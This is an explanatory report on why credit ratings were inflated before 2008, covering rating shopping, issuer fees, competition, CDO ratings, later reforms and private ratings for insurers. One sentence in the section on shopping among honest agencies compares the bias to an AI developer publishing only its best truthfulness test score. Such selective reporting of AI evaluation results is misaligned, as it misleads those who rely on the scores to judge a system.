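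In this model, adding a second agency usually makes things worse, even though two opinions contain more information than one. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the favourable report and sells to trusting investors at a high price. Investors and issuers, taken together, are therefore better off with one honest agency than with two. If agencies inflate their ratings, having two is no better than having one.

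Competition could still be worthwhile if it made agencies honest, because two honest agencies are better than one dishonest one. It reduces the fee an agency can charge for an inflated grade, but it also reduces the future profit the agency risks by inflating. When Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, these two effects cancel out. Paying agencies regardless of the grade they give would remove their reason to inflate, but an issuer could still hide a bad report unless the agency had to publish it.

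### Shopping among honest agencies

Shopping alone can inflate ratings, even when each agency is right on average. Suppose three agencies rate a security, and their errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the best, the published rating will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of one agency's error). With two agencies, it will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations.

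The bias grows with the size of the errors, as this illustration shows:

| Agencies consulted | Average inflation if the typical error is half a step on the rating scale | Average inflation if the typical error is two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.3 steps | 1.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.4 steps | 1.7 steps |
| 5 | 0.6 steps | 2.3 steps |

An AI developer that ran several tests of truthfulness and published only the best score would benefit from the same arithmetic.

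The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea in 2009 to explain why ratings shopping seemed to become a problem only shortly before the crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s and could have shopped throughout, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until then. In their model, every agency reports honestly, but the assets become more complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping. They disagree more about a complicated security, so the highest rating is further from the truth. Shopping could therefore have been nearly harmless for decades and become a problem when CDOs arrived, without the agencies becoming less honest.

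The bias misleads only investors who fail to allow for it. Someone who knew that an issuer had consulted three agencies and published the best rating could discount that rating. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic than the other theorists partly for this sort of reason. They accept that some distortion will always remain, because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it, but in their model reputation still ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than issuer fees. In the mortgage market, though, investors often lacked the information they needed to discount ratings correctly. Brian Clarkson of Moody's acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired.

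How much did shopping matter before 2008? Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a rating from only one agency were more likely to suffer a downgrade by January 2008, and a more severe one, especially if that agency was S&P. This is what one would expect if arrangers had picked the most generous grade. But more than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. (Some room remains, because the best two of three honest ratings are still too high by 0.42 standard deviations on average.)

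The arithmetic also depends on the agencies' errors being independent. But all three had estimated mortgage losses from years of rising house prices, so they shared much of their error. When the agencies make the same mistake, an arranger gains nothing by choosing between them, and a second rating doesn't protect an investor. Shopping probably made mortgage ratings worse, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the failures.

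### Fitch's growth as a test of competition

Before and after the crisis, many policymakers wanted more competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested how competition affected corporate bond ratings, a market Moody's and S&P had long dominated. Fitch recapitalised under new managers in 1989, merged with the agency IBCA in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

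Fitch grew more in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 29 to 34 percent in utilities. This variation let Becker and Milbourn test whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more in the industries where Fitch gained more share. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

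Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the yields that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at distinguishing risky companies from safe ones, which is a more serious problem than a uniform rise in ratings because investors could correct for a uniform rise. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's market share was at the 25th percentile, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was at the 75th.

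Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the reward for a good reputation. An agency that expects less future business has less to lose from damaging its reputation, as the last row of the earlier table illustrates.

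Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was becoming harder to predict, in which case ratings there would have deteriorated anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested for this and found that companies' accounts did not become worse predictors of default in those industries. They also replaced Fitch's actual market share with a forecast based only on its 1995 share, since Fitch tended to grow faster where it had started small. Events late in the period can hardly have influenced that forecast.

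These checks have not settled the matter. Other economists controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Their finding weakens the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it is less clear whether it also explains why ratings predicted default less well. For government debt, the results depend on which agency is the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller Toronto agency, did. The corporate evidence also cannot show how competition affected mortgage ratings, because Fitch was already well established in that market.

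Competition has helped in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurers' ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market previously served only by A.M. Best. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of equity analysts, who forecast company earnings. Their forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating. Equity analysts are also paid indirectly by the investors who use their research, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from quick feedback or from who pays.

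## How much of the inflation came from who paid?

S&P began charging corporate issuers in 1974, which allows a clean test of the fee's effect because Moody's already charged them and was rating the same bonds. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' grades for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still sold its ratings to investors, its grades were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's grades rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the gap closed.

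A recession or a new regulation should have affected Moody's grades too, so neither easily explains why S&P's grades rose to match them. Jiang and colleagues also found the rise only in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where fees were most likely to matter. The effect was small, about 0.1 percentage points of yield, or $51,000 a year in interest for the average bond.

The rise in S&P's ratings to Moody's level does not prove that the new ratings were wrong. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, and issuers who paid may have shared confidential information that justified a better grade. But it seems unlikely that this information would have favoured only the bonds with the most at stake, so S&P more likely favoured issuers in return for their fees. The evidence is limited to one change at one firm, in a market for ordinary corporate bonds, three decades before the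 crisis.

### Better grades for better clients

By the 2000s all three big agencies charged issuers, so researchers studying mortgage securities had no change of payer to examine and compared more valuable clients with less valuable ones instead. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) summarises work by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that large issuers received more favourable ratings than small ones and that the large issuers' securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields on those securities, so they were at least partly aware of the risk. A weakness of this comparison is that large issuers may differ from small ones in other ways, such as the quality of the loans they buy.

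Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. An issuer's skill and reputation are the same whichever agency it hires, so they cannot explain why one agency rates its debt more favorably than another. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more structured debt rating business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount.

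To compare whole deals, Efing and Hau converted each letter grade into the extra yield that investors typically demanded for it, then averaged these yields across the deal's tranches, weighted by size. A lower score means better grades. Investors wanted about 0.78 percentage points more on a BBB tranche than on a AAA one, so a deal that is 90 percent AAA and 10 percent BBB scores 0.078. If another agency rates the lower tranche A, for which investors wanted only 0.26 points more than on a AAA one, the score falls to 0.026.

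Their sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs. After allowing for late loan payments, insurance and other signs of risk, they found that an agency gave better grades to issuers that brought it more business. A one-standard-deviation increase in business, roughly a fourfold rise, improved the score by 41 percent, or about 0.04 percentage points on an average of 0.10. The effect was larger for complex deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, and appeared at all three agencies.

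Causation could partly run the other way, because an issuer will take more deals to an agency whose honest methods happen to rate them higher. That would be rating shopping rather than catering, though the issuer-pays model makes both possible. The sample is also weak evidence about American subprime loans, since 620 of its 672 deals were European. Efing and Hau's method detects only favours to some clients relative to others, so it would miss inflation that an agency applied equally to all its clients.

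### Departures from the agency's own model

Another approach is to compare an agency's grades with its own model's results. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) does this for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using S&P's data. The model estimates the worst plausible loss, which determines how much cushion the AAA tranche needs and therefore how large that tranche can be.

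Under the model, about 63 percent of the average CDO qualified for a AAA grade, but S&P gave that grade to about 75 percent. S&P departed from the model in the issuer's favour in 84 percent of cases. The increase was largest for the fifth of CDOs with the worst model results, where 42.6 percent of the average deal qualified for AAA and S&P added another 26.8 percentage points. The fifth with the best model results gained almost nothing.

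An agency can have good reasons to overrule its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, but Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades, the opposite of what one would expect if S&P's analysts had known something the model missed. In the 2012 published version, they add that the adjustments led to increasingly large AAA tranches.

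S&P also seems to have applied the wrong standard within the model. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met S&P's published AAA limit on the chance of default, and more than 90 percent met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches rated AAA would have averaged BBB if S&P had followed both its model and its standards, and that the difference was worth $86 billion across the sample.

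These departures are large, but they do not reveal a motive. Every issuer in the sample paid for its rating, so the comparison cannot show what S&P would have done if investors had paid. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang came closer to the motive by examining 716 CDOs for which they had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The two agencies' estimates of default correlation differed by an average of 57 percent, yet both agencies usually gave AAA ratings to tranches of the same size.

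The agencies reached this agreement partly by adjusting towards the more lenient one. When Moody's assumptions supported a AAA tranche 10 percent larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about 7 percent. When S&P's assumptions supported the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5 percent. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had indicated. After the crash, each agency downgraded most heavily the CDOs that it had originally judged riskier than its rival had, which suggests that each had believed its original judgement but set it aside.

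This is the best evidence of catering in the CDO market, although Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that S&P may have been responding to information outside its model. They also found, among 2,790 CDOs, that AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If the agencies had rated honestly and bankers had merely shopped for the best rating, the tranches with two ratings should have defaulted less often. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with only one rating did worse in their sample, but their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

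### Agencies that investors pay

A few smaller agencies still sell their ratings to investors. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), whose work Efing and Hau summarise, compared one of these, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's and found that Rapid Ratings' grades were timelier and more accurate. But the two firms differ in more than who pays them. An agency whose downgrades can force insurers to sell a bond has a reason to downgrade slowly, whoever pays it, and when a company is failing, a slow downgrade looks like an inflated grade.

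Xia studied Egan-Jones, which also charges investors, and found that competition from it improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn, by contrast, found that ratings deteriorated as Fitch, which charges issuers, gained market share. Perhaps a competitor improves ratings when it exposes errors but not when it bids for the same clients. However, Egan-Jones chooses which companies to cover and may choose those that investors have already begun to examine more closely.

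Investor-paid agencies have biases of their own. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants to earn more without holding more capital would welcome such upgrades. Fazeli concludes that rules based on ratings encourage inflated ratings regardless of who pays for them.

### Housing, correlation and regulation

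Those who blame the models can point out that CDOs had very different outcomes even though issuers paid for all their ratings. Griffin and Tang's sample included both collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which hold corporate loans, and CDOs that held bonds, mostly mortgage-backed securities or tranches of other CDOs.

| What the CDO held | Average grade of its holdings | Share of the deal rated AAA | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
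|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans (CLOs) | B+ | 72.6% | 30.0% |
| Bonds | BB- | 72.8% | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | A- | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | BBB | 71.5% | 63.0% |

Issuers paid for all of these ratings, and the AAA tranches were of similar size, but the CDOs with the best-rated holdings did much worse than those that held junk-rated corporate loans. One would expect this if the agencies had misjudged housing in particular, because they rated the mortgage securities too highly and then based the CDO ratings on those grades. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard thesis on 735 CDOs of asset-backed securities, likewise attributes their poor performance mainly to low-quality holdings from 2006 and 2007 that were exposed to American housing.

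Firms that earned no rating fees made the same mistake with their own money. By the end of 2008 Citigroup had written off $34 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion, according to figures Benmelech and Dlugosz collected. Their employees had bonuses to protect, but it is hard to believe the firms would have kept so much of a product they knew was bad.

The main reply is that fees can affect a model's assumptions as well as its use. S&P delayed a stricter mortgage model partly to protect its market share, so some of what looks like honest error may have had a commercial cause. Commercial motives cannot explain all of the error, because banks and investors with no stake in S&P's market share were also too optimistic about house prices.

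By June 2008, at least 44 SEC rules used ratings. Partnoy and others who blame regulation argue that buyers wanted inflated grades as much as sellers did. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) formalized this argument and predicted that agencies would inflate grades for hard-to-assess securities that bring their holders regulatory benefits. Mortgage CDOs met both conditions.

Regulation explains why investors wanted high grades better than it explains why they wanted AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that money market funds could hold securities in any of the top three rating categories, and that AA+ bonds had defaulted about as rarely as AAA ones. Yet arrangers typically turned 70 to 85 percent of a deal into AAA securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors thought of AAA as riskless. Regulation also cannot explain why an agency gave better grades to clients that brought it more business,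 since the same rules applied to all of them.

### Two years with almost no new deals

Douglas Lucas argues more directly against blaming the fee in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023). Sales of new subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and then almost to zero. From July 2007 to June 2009, S&P had practically no new subprime business to win by being generous, and it had a damaged reputation to repair. If fees had been the main cause of inflated grades, he argues, S&P should have corrected them quickly.

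In April 2008 analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a widely used subprime index would lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. In July the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P rated 39 of these investment grade. By July market prices also implied very heavy losses, so the warning was public.

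Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. He argues that the issuer-pays model contributed indirectly, because together with regulation it had let S&P prosper for decades without being good at credit analysis. Lucas wrote some of the UBS research he uses as a benchmark, but the later losses support that research.

The argument is strong evidence that removing the fee would not by itself make ratings accurate. It is weaker evidence about how the grades became inflated, because S&P assigned them while it was still competing for deals. An agency might also be slow to correct its mistakes for reasons other than poor skill. Rapid downgrades would have angered investors who held the bonds and helped anyone suing S&P, and the banks that had arranged the subprime deals still needed ratings for other securities.

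### Why corporate ratings held up better

Companies also pay for the ratings on their bonds, but those ratings held up far better in recessions. In 2002, after a wave of bankruptcies, Moody's downgraded 30 percent of the corporate bonds it rated, but by an average of only 1.8 steps, compared with 5.6 steps for structured securities in 2008. Agencies also gave AAA, the top grade, to only 11.6 percent of corporate bonds by value between 1997 and 2007, compared with 84 percent of CDO securities.

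The conflict also affected corporate ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was greater for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Defaults are rare, so small differences in risk are hard to detect, but the result agrees with what happened at S&P after 1974. It remains to be explained why the same conflict did so much less damage in one market than in the other.

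*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports the agencies' argument that inaccurate ratings were confined to securitised products and resulted from the complexity of those products. Complexity explains why the errors were large, but not why they were so often generous, unless the agencies shared an optimistic assumption or issuers could choose among the agencies' errors. Both were true of mortgage securities. Efing and Hau's finding that good clients gained most on complex deals suggests that complexity also made favours easier to hide.

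The agencies also relied on fewer clients for mortgage ratings than for corporate ratings. A few banks brought most of the mortgage deals, whereas Moody's corporate database covers more than 11,000 companies and other borrowers, so losing one of them costs it little.

Structured securities also brought in more money. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 by Cornaggia and co-authors, who found a link between the revenue from a type of security and how its ratings performed. Structured securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they had unusually high default rates. But they were also the most exposed to the housing crash, so the link does not prove that the revenue caused the failures.

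The short track record of mortgage CDOs probably mattered at least as much. Moody's has records of corporate ratings going back to 1920, which cover the Depression and many recessions. Banks first issued CDOs of asset-backed securities in 1999 and didn't fill them mainly with subprime and similar mortgage securities until 2003, so nobody had seen how mortgage CDOs performed when house prices fell.

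Arrangers could also design a security around the rating model, whereas an ordinary company cannot so easily redesign itself to get a better rating. The agencies gave arrangers the software for free, so they could test a deal before asking for a rating. A bank that tries many combinations of loans will tend to settle on those whose risk the model underestimates, even if the agency is honest, and no matter who pays it.

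No study has cleanly separated the effects of these differences, because they all occurred together. CLOs offer a partial test. They were also complex, and banks could design them around the same kind of software, but they had a better record. This suggests that the untested assumptions about housing did more damage than complexity alone.

### The case for issuer payment

Defenders of issuer-pays do not deny the conflict of interest. Mandel argues that the model's great advantage is that everyone can see the ratings for free, so investors, journalists and academics can check them. An agency that relies on subscriptions cannot make its ratings free to everyone.

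Mandel also argues that investors would be biased customers. Before buying a bond, they would prefer a low rating, because the issuer must then offer more interest. Once they own it, they would not want the agency to downgrade it, especially if their own clients or regulators are watching. Fazeli's results for Egan-Jones support the general point that investors can want a flattering rating.

Mandel's claim that the bias is partly self-correcting is less convincing for CDOs. Mandel cites a 2019 study in which investors demanded higher yields on bonds with upward-biased ratings, and a study by He, Qian and Strahan found something similar for large issuers' mortgage securities. But Griffin and colleagues found that the yields on new CDOs did not reflect the agencies' adjustments or their disagreements. Mandel also says agencies face less pressure because most buyers want several ratings, yet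 the CDOs with two ratings did worse than those with one. Even when investors recognize that a grade is inflated, a capital rule that relies on it still lets an insurer hold too little capital.

### How large was the effect?

There is good evidence, from different periods, countries and methods, that issuer payment raises grades. The effect is usually largest where the agency had most to gain. For corporate bonds it appears to have been a fraction of a rating category. For CDOs it was probably much larger, but the studies cannot show how much of the inflation in S&P's ratings was due to fees and how much to poor judgement.

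Most of these studies would also miss any inflation that benefited all clients equally, including inflation caused by a reluctance to adopt stricter models, so their estimates may be too low. A better test would compare the agencies' grades with those that an investor-paid agency gave the same mortgage securities using the same data. That agency would probably also have underestimated the housing crash, as banks did when investing their own money. Fees plausibly made the AAA tranches larger and their cushions thinner, while the errors about housing and correlation explain why so many tranches failed at once.

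## What did the reforms after 2008 change, and have ratings improved?

The reforms left the issuer-pays model in place. Lawmakers tried to let officials inspect the agencies, let outsiders check their work, and stop regulations from depending on ratings. In the United States, a law passed in 2006, before the crash, set out how an agency could register as an NRSRO and let the SEC examine those that did. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, added much of the rest, though the SEC did not write many of the detailed rules until 2014. The act also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits and called for a study of a board that would assign them to deals.

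### Inspecting the process but not the grades

SEC staff examine every NRSRO at least once a year. They check whether it follows its own methods, controls its conflicts of interest and handles complaints properly. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or methods, so staff do not check whether the ratings are right. In their January 2025 report, they warn that registration is not a "seal of approval".

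An inspector with these powers in 2006 could have noticed that S&P was departing from its own CDO model, but could have done nothing about the model's assumption that mortgage securities would rarely fail together.

The agencies seem to follow their own procedures better than they used to. In 2013, inspectors found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods (Carrier Management, 2013). Four of the smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business, and all the large agencies kept inadequate records of rating decisions. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, inspectors still found problems at eight of the ten agencies, but most were narrower, such as directors using personal email accounts. The comparison is rough because inspectors choose different things to examine each year.

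A rule the SEC adopted in 2014 bars anyone who helps determine a rating from also selling ratings or being influenced by sales considerations. The January 2025 report describes two recent cases at unnamed small agencies. In one, a senior employee who marketed ratings told an analyst that many ratings needed action, and the agency hurriedly called a committee to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings but sent the employee a warning letter. In the other, the agency judged its analysts by a system that rewarded speed regardless of quality and appeared to serve sales targets. It dropped the system after inspectors objected.

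In September 2024 the SEC settled cases against six agencies, including all of the big three, for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. This is worrying because sales influence is hard to prove without written evidence.

The inspectors also found that one large and one medium-sized agency had not recorded why an asset-backed security's rating differed materially from the model's result. SEC rules now require that record. Griffin and Tang had to use S&P's data to reconstruct such differences years after the deals closed. Inspectors can now ask for the explanation, though they still have no power to reject a bad one.

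### Helping outsiders to check

After the crisis, the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 to stop arrangers from blocking unwelcome ratings by withholding loan data. An agency may now rate a structured security only if the arranger promises to post whatever it gives that agency on a password-protected website that other NRSROs can read. A rival agency could then publish an unsolicited rating and expose one that was too generous.

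Few agencies have used the data. Rating a pool of mortgages takes weeks, and the rule did not provide for anyone to pay them for it. The rule also requires an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages browsing. An agency that embarrassed an arranger could also expect to lose that arranger's later business. Commentary takes less work than a rating. According to Private Banker International, the SEC noted in its 2013 annual report that agencies were issuing unsolicited commentary on ratings.

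The agencies must also publish their methods, standard statistics on how their ratings performed, and the history of each published rating. With each new rating, they must describe the data they relied on and how sensitive the rating is to their assumptions. These disclosures should make reputation a stronger check on the agencies, since they help investors tell honest mistakes from ones that served an agency's interests. But this requires complete data, and one of the three large agencies left a significant number of ratings out of its published histories for several years. Publishing methods also helps arrangers tailor deals to them, as the agencies' free software already did.

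### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to take away the regulatory licence that ratings carried. It ordered federal agencies to find every rule that relied on ratings and replace the reference with their own standard of creditworthiness. The SEC took ratings out of its rule on broker-dealers' capital, where the NRSRO category began in 1975. Banking regulators also replaced them, and an American bank can now calculate the capital it must hold against a securitisation tranche with a formula based on the tranche's place in the order of losses and how many of the loans are in trouble.

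Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that reliance on ratings survived these reforms, and much evidence supports him. The written guidelines of many pension funds and other investors require ratings from particular agencies, often naming Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indices do the same, and funds that track an index buy the bonds in it. Index funds' share of the assets of long-term American funds rose from 21 percent in 2011 to 43 percent in 2021. Section 939A does not apply to these private arrangements.

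It also does not bind the states, which regulate insurance. American insurers still use the ratings of the bonds they hold to calculate how much capital they need.

### Europe's limited rotation

The European Union had no comparable system of supervision before the crisis. It has since required agencies to register, and in 2011 it put a single body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in charge of supervising them. ESMA can fine an agency or withdraw its registration but, like the SEC, may not interfere with the content of ratings.

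Europe, unlike the United States, requires some issuers to change rating agency periodically. In 2011 the European Commission proposed this rule for issuers generally. An agency that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it, but also less reason to learn its business thoroughly. The 2013 law applies rotation only to resecuritisations, which are securities built from other securitised tranches, as mortgage CDOs were. Their issuers must normally change agency after four years. Investors had largely stopped buying such products by 2013, so the rule has produced little evidence about whether rotation works.

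### Who rates what now

Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued 98.8 percent of the ratings outstanding from NRSROs in 2007 and 94.15 percent at the end of 2023. These totals hide a large change, because more than three-quarters of all ratings are on government debt, where the big three have hardly any competition. The SEC staff's figures for other markets look quite different:

| Agency | All ratings, end of 2023 | Ratings other than government debt, end of 2023 | US mortgage securities, first half of 2024 | US CLOs, first half of 2024 |
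|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 32.8% | 14.8% | 54.4% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 47.5% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 20.0% | 62.6% | 41.0% |
| DBRS | 3.0% | 11.3% | 46.0% | none |
| KBRA | 1.4% | 4.2% | 42.5% | 0.7% |

The last two columns show each agency's share of newly issued deals by value. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most deals carry several ratings. Before the crisis, S&P rated at least 92 percent of mortgage deals. We cannot tell from market shares alone whether arrangers left S&P and Moody's because those two had become stricter or because investors no longer trusted their mortgage ratings.

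Issuers still pay for most ratings. A few agencies sell subscriptions, and SEC staff report that investors increasingly commission ratings themselves, often ones the agency never publishes.

### Lower grades, but less informative

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), compared corporate bond ratings before and after Congress passed the law in July 2010. Other things being equal, ratings were lower afterwards, and they were also less useful. The agencies gave more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for bonds that did not default within a year, and bond prices reacted less to downgrades.

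They attribute this to the agencies protecting themselves. An agency that fears blame for a default can grade everyone more harshly, but investors learn nothing from harsh grades for sound companies. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which is where Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect, according to Becker and Milbourn.

The law covered every NRSRO, so there is no unaffected group of American agencies to compare them with. The crisis had also damaged the agencies' reputations, which might have made them more cautious even without a new law. Dimitrov and colleagues found that neither the business cycle nor changes in the companies explained their results, but the effect of the scandal itself is harder to rule out. False warnings are also an imprecise measure, because most bonds that deserve a speculative grade do not default in any given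 year, and fewer default in a recovery such as the one after 2010.

The study also concerns ordinary corporate bonds, which the agencies had not badly overrated. We don't yet know whether ratings of mortgage securities have improved, because those given since the reforms have not been tested by a fall in house prices like that of 2007 to 2009. A better test has come from a market that barely existed when Congress wrote the law.

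### Private ratings for insurers

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies, and securities built from those loans. Life insurers have bought large amounts of it. Many of these assets have only a private letter rating, which the agency sends to its client and selected investors but does not publish. American life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets grew from $46 billion in 2018, or 1.5 percent of their bond portfolios, to $481 billion in 2025, or about 12 percent, according to figures in Institutional Investor.

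Insurers have a strong interest in high ratings because they must hold less capital against higher-rated bonds. An insurer must hold about $1.5 million of capital against a $100 million bond rated BBB, and more than twice as much if the bond is rated BB+ or BB. If the bond deserves a BB, a BBB rating therefore frees more than $1.5 million for the insurer to distribute to its owners or use for more business.

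Hardly anyone could challenge these private ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, accepted a rating from any agency registered with the SEC, and the SEC is not allowed to judge the quality of ratings. The NAIC admitted in 2024 that this could amount to "blind reliance". Because the ratings were not published, journalists and rival agencies could not check them either. SEC staff think this makes the pressure to shop for ratings more acute than in the public market.

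In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025) that private ratings lack outside validation and could obscure the true risk of complex assets. Harris and Healy (2025), in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, reported the Bank's warning that these ratings may have been "systematically inflated".

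In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School tried to measure how inflated private ratings are. They used insurers' regulatory filings to compare privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. They counted a bond as failing if the insurer later recorded an impairment, an accounting loss that it does not expect to be temporary. Privately rated assets were about twice as likely to become impaired, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Their impairment rate was still below 1 percent, but the study covered fairly good years.

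Li and colleagues expressed the gap in grades by working out how quickly impairments rise among public ratings as the grade falls. They concluded that private ratings were two to three steps, or notches, too high, so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. Correcting the difference would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

Morningstar, which owns DBRS, said the study made "egregious errors and assumptions" and complained that it lumped all the agencies together. Egan-Jones declined to comment. In a detailed reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) argue that an impairment is neither a default nor a downgrade, and that the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They add that the study's best evidence comes from speculative-grade bonds, which are only about a tenth of the privately rated total, yet its capital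 estimate lowers every private rating by two notches. Even with that reduction, they say, the extra capital comes to about 0.5 percent of what the industry has.

KBRA is right that the capital shortfall is small, and that the study cannot show KBRA's own ratings are inflated because the data do not identify which agency rated which bond. Its objection to impairments is weaker. Insurers decide when to record impairments, and an insurer that wants to look healthy has a reason to delay, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. KBRA also mentions, but does not answer, the study's finding that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often than publicly rated ones. Fewer downgrades are not evidence of sound ratings if those bonds have higher losses.

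A second study has since weakened KBRA's point about speculative-grade bonds. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. The extra default risk of privately rated bonds was equivalent to about one rating notch across all grades and about three notches among investment-grade bonds.

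Drexler and Polacek also found that insurers earned yields 1.26 percentage points higher on newly purchased bonds with private ratings than on comparable bonds with public ratings, so the insurers knew the bonds had drawbacks. Part of the extra yield compensates them for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Ratings aren't meant to measure that, so treating the whole yield gap as ratings inflation would overstate the inflation.

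They also looked at why insurers wanted private ratings. In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing its six broad capital categories with a scale of twenty, so that almost every rating notch would affect the capital an insurer needs. The insurers that faced the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings the most. If privacy were the attraction, insurers should have taken up private ratings to a similar degree however the change affected them.

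In the bonds that Drexler and Polacek studied, investors paid for the private ratings. In the early 1970s, when investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's grades were lower. But S&P's subscribers all read the same manual, and none of them had commissioned the grade of a bond it held. An insurer that orders a private rating is in much the same position as an issuer, because it chooses the agency, wants a high grade, and is rewarded by a regulator for getting one.

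The NAIC examined 109 securities that its staff had graded and that later received a private rating. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The NAIC withdrew the study after the industry protested. The sample was small and probably not typical, since an insurer has most reason to seek another opinion when the first was harsh. But seeking a higher rating for that reason would be rating shopping, and the insurer would still hold too little capital.

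The NAIC has continued to tighten its rules. Since January 2026, its staff and state regulators have been able to challenge a rating they think is not a reasonable assessment of risk, for instance because the bond's yield is much higher than its grade implies. By June, the NAIC was working on a wider test of ratings that could lead it to bar agencies with persistent problems. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that its measures in September included new checks on ratings. These powers let a regulator question the grade itself, which the SEC still cannot do.

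### Egan-Jones and the SEC

Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency that Xia and Fazeli studied, says it warned of trouble at Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the larger agencies did. It is now one of the two largest providers of private ratings to insurers.

Egan-Jones has had poor relations with the SEC for years. In January 2013 the SEC revoked its registration to rate asset-backed and government securities, after accusing it of lying in its application. The SEC also barred its president and owner, Sean Egan, from those two businesses. The firm could reapply after 18 months but did not until October 2025.

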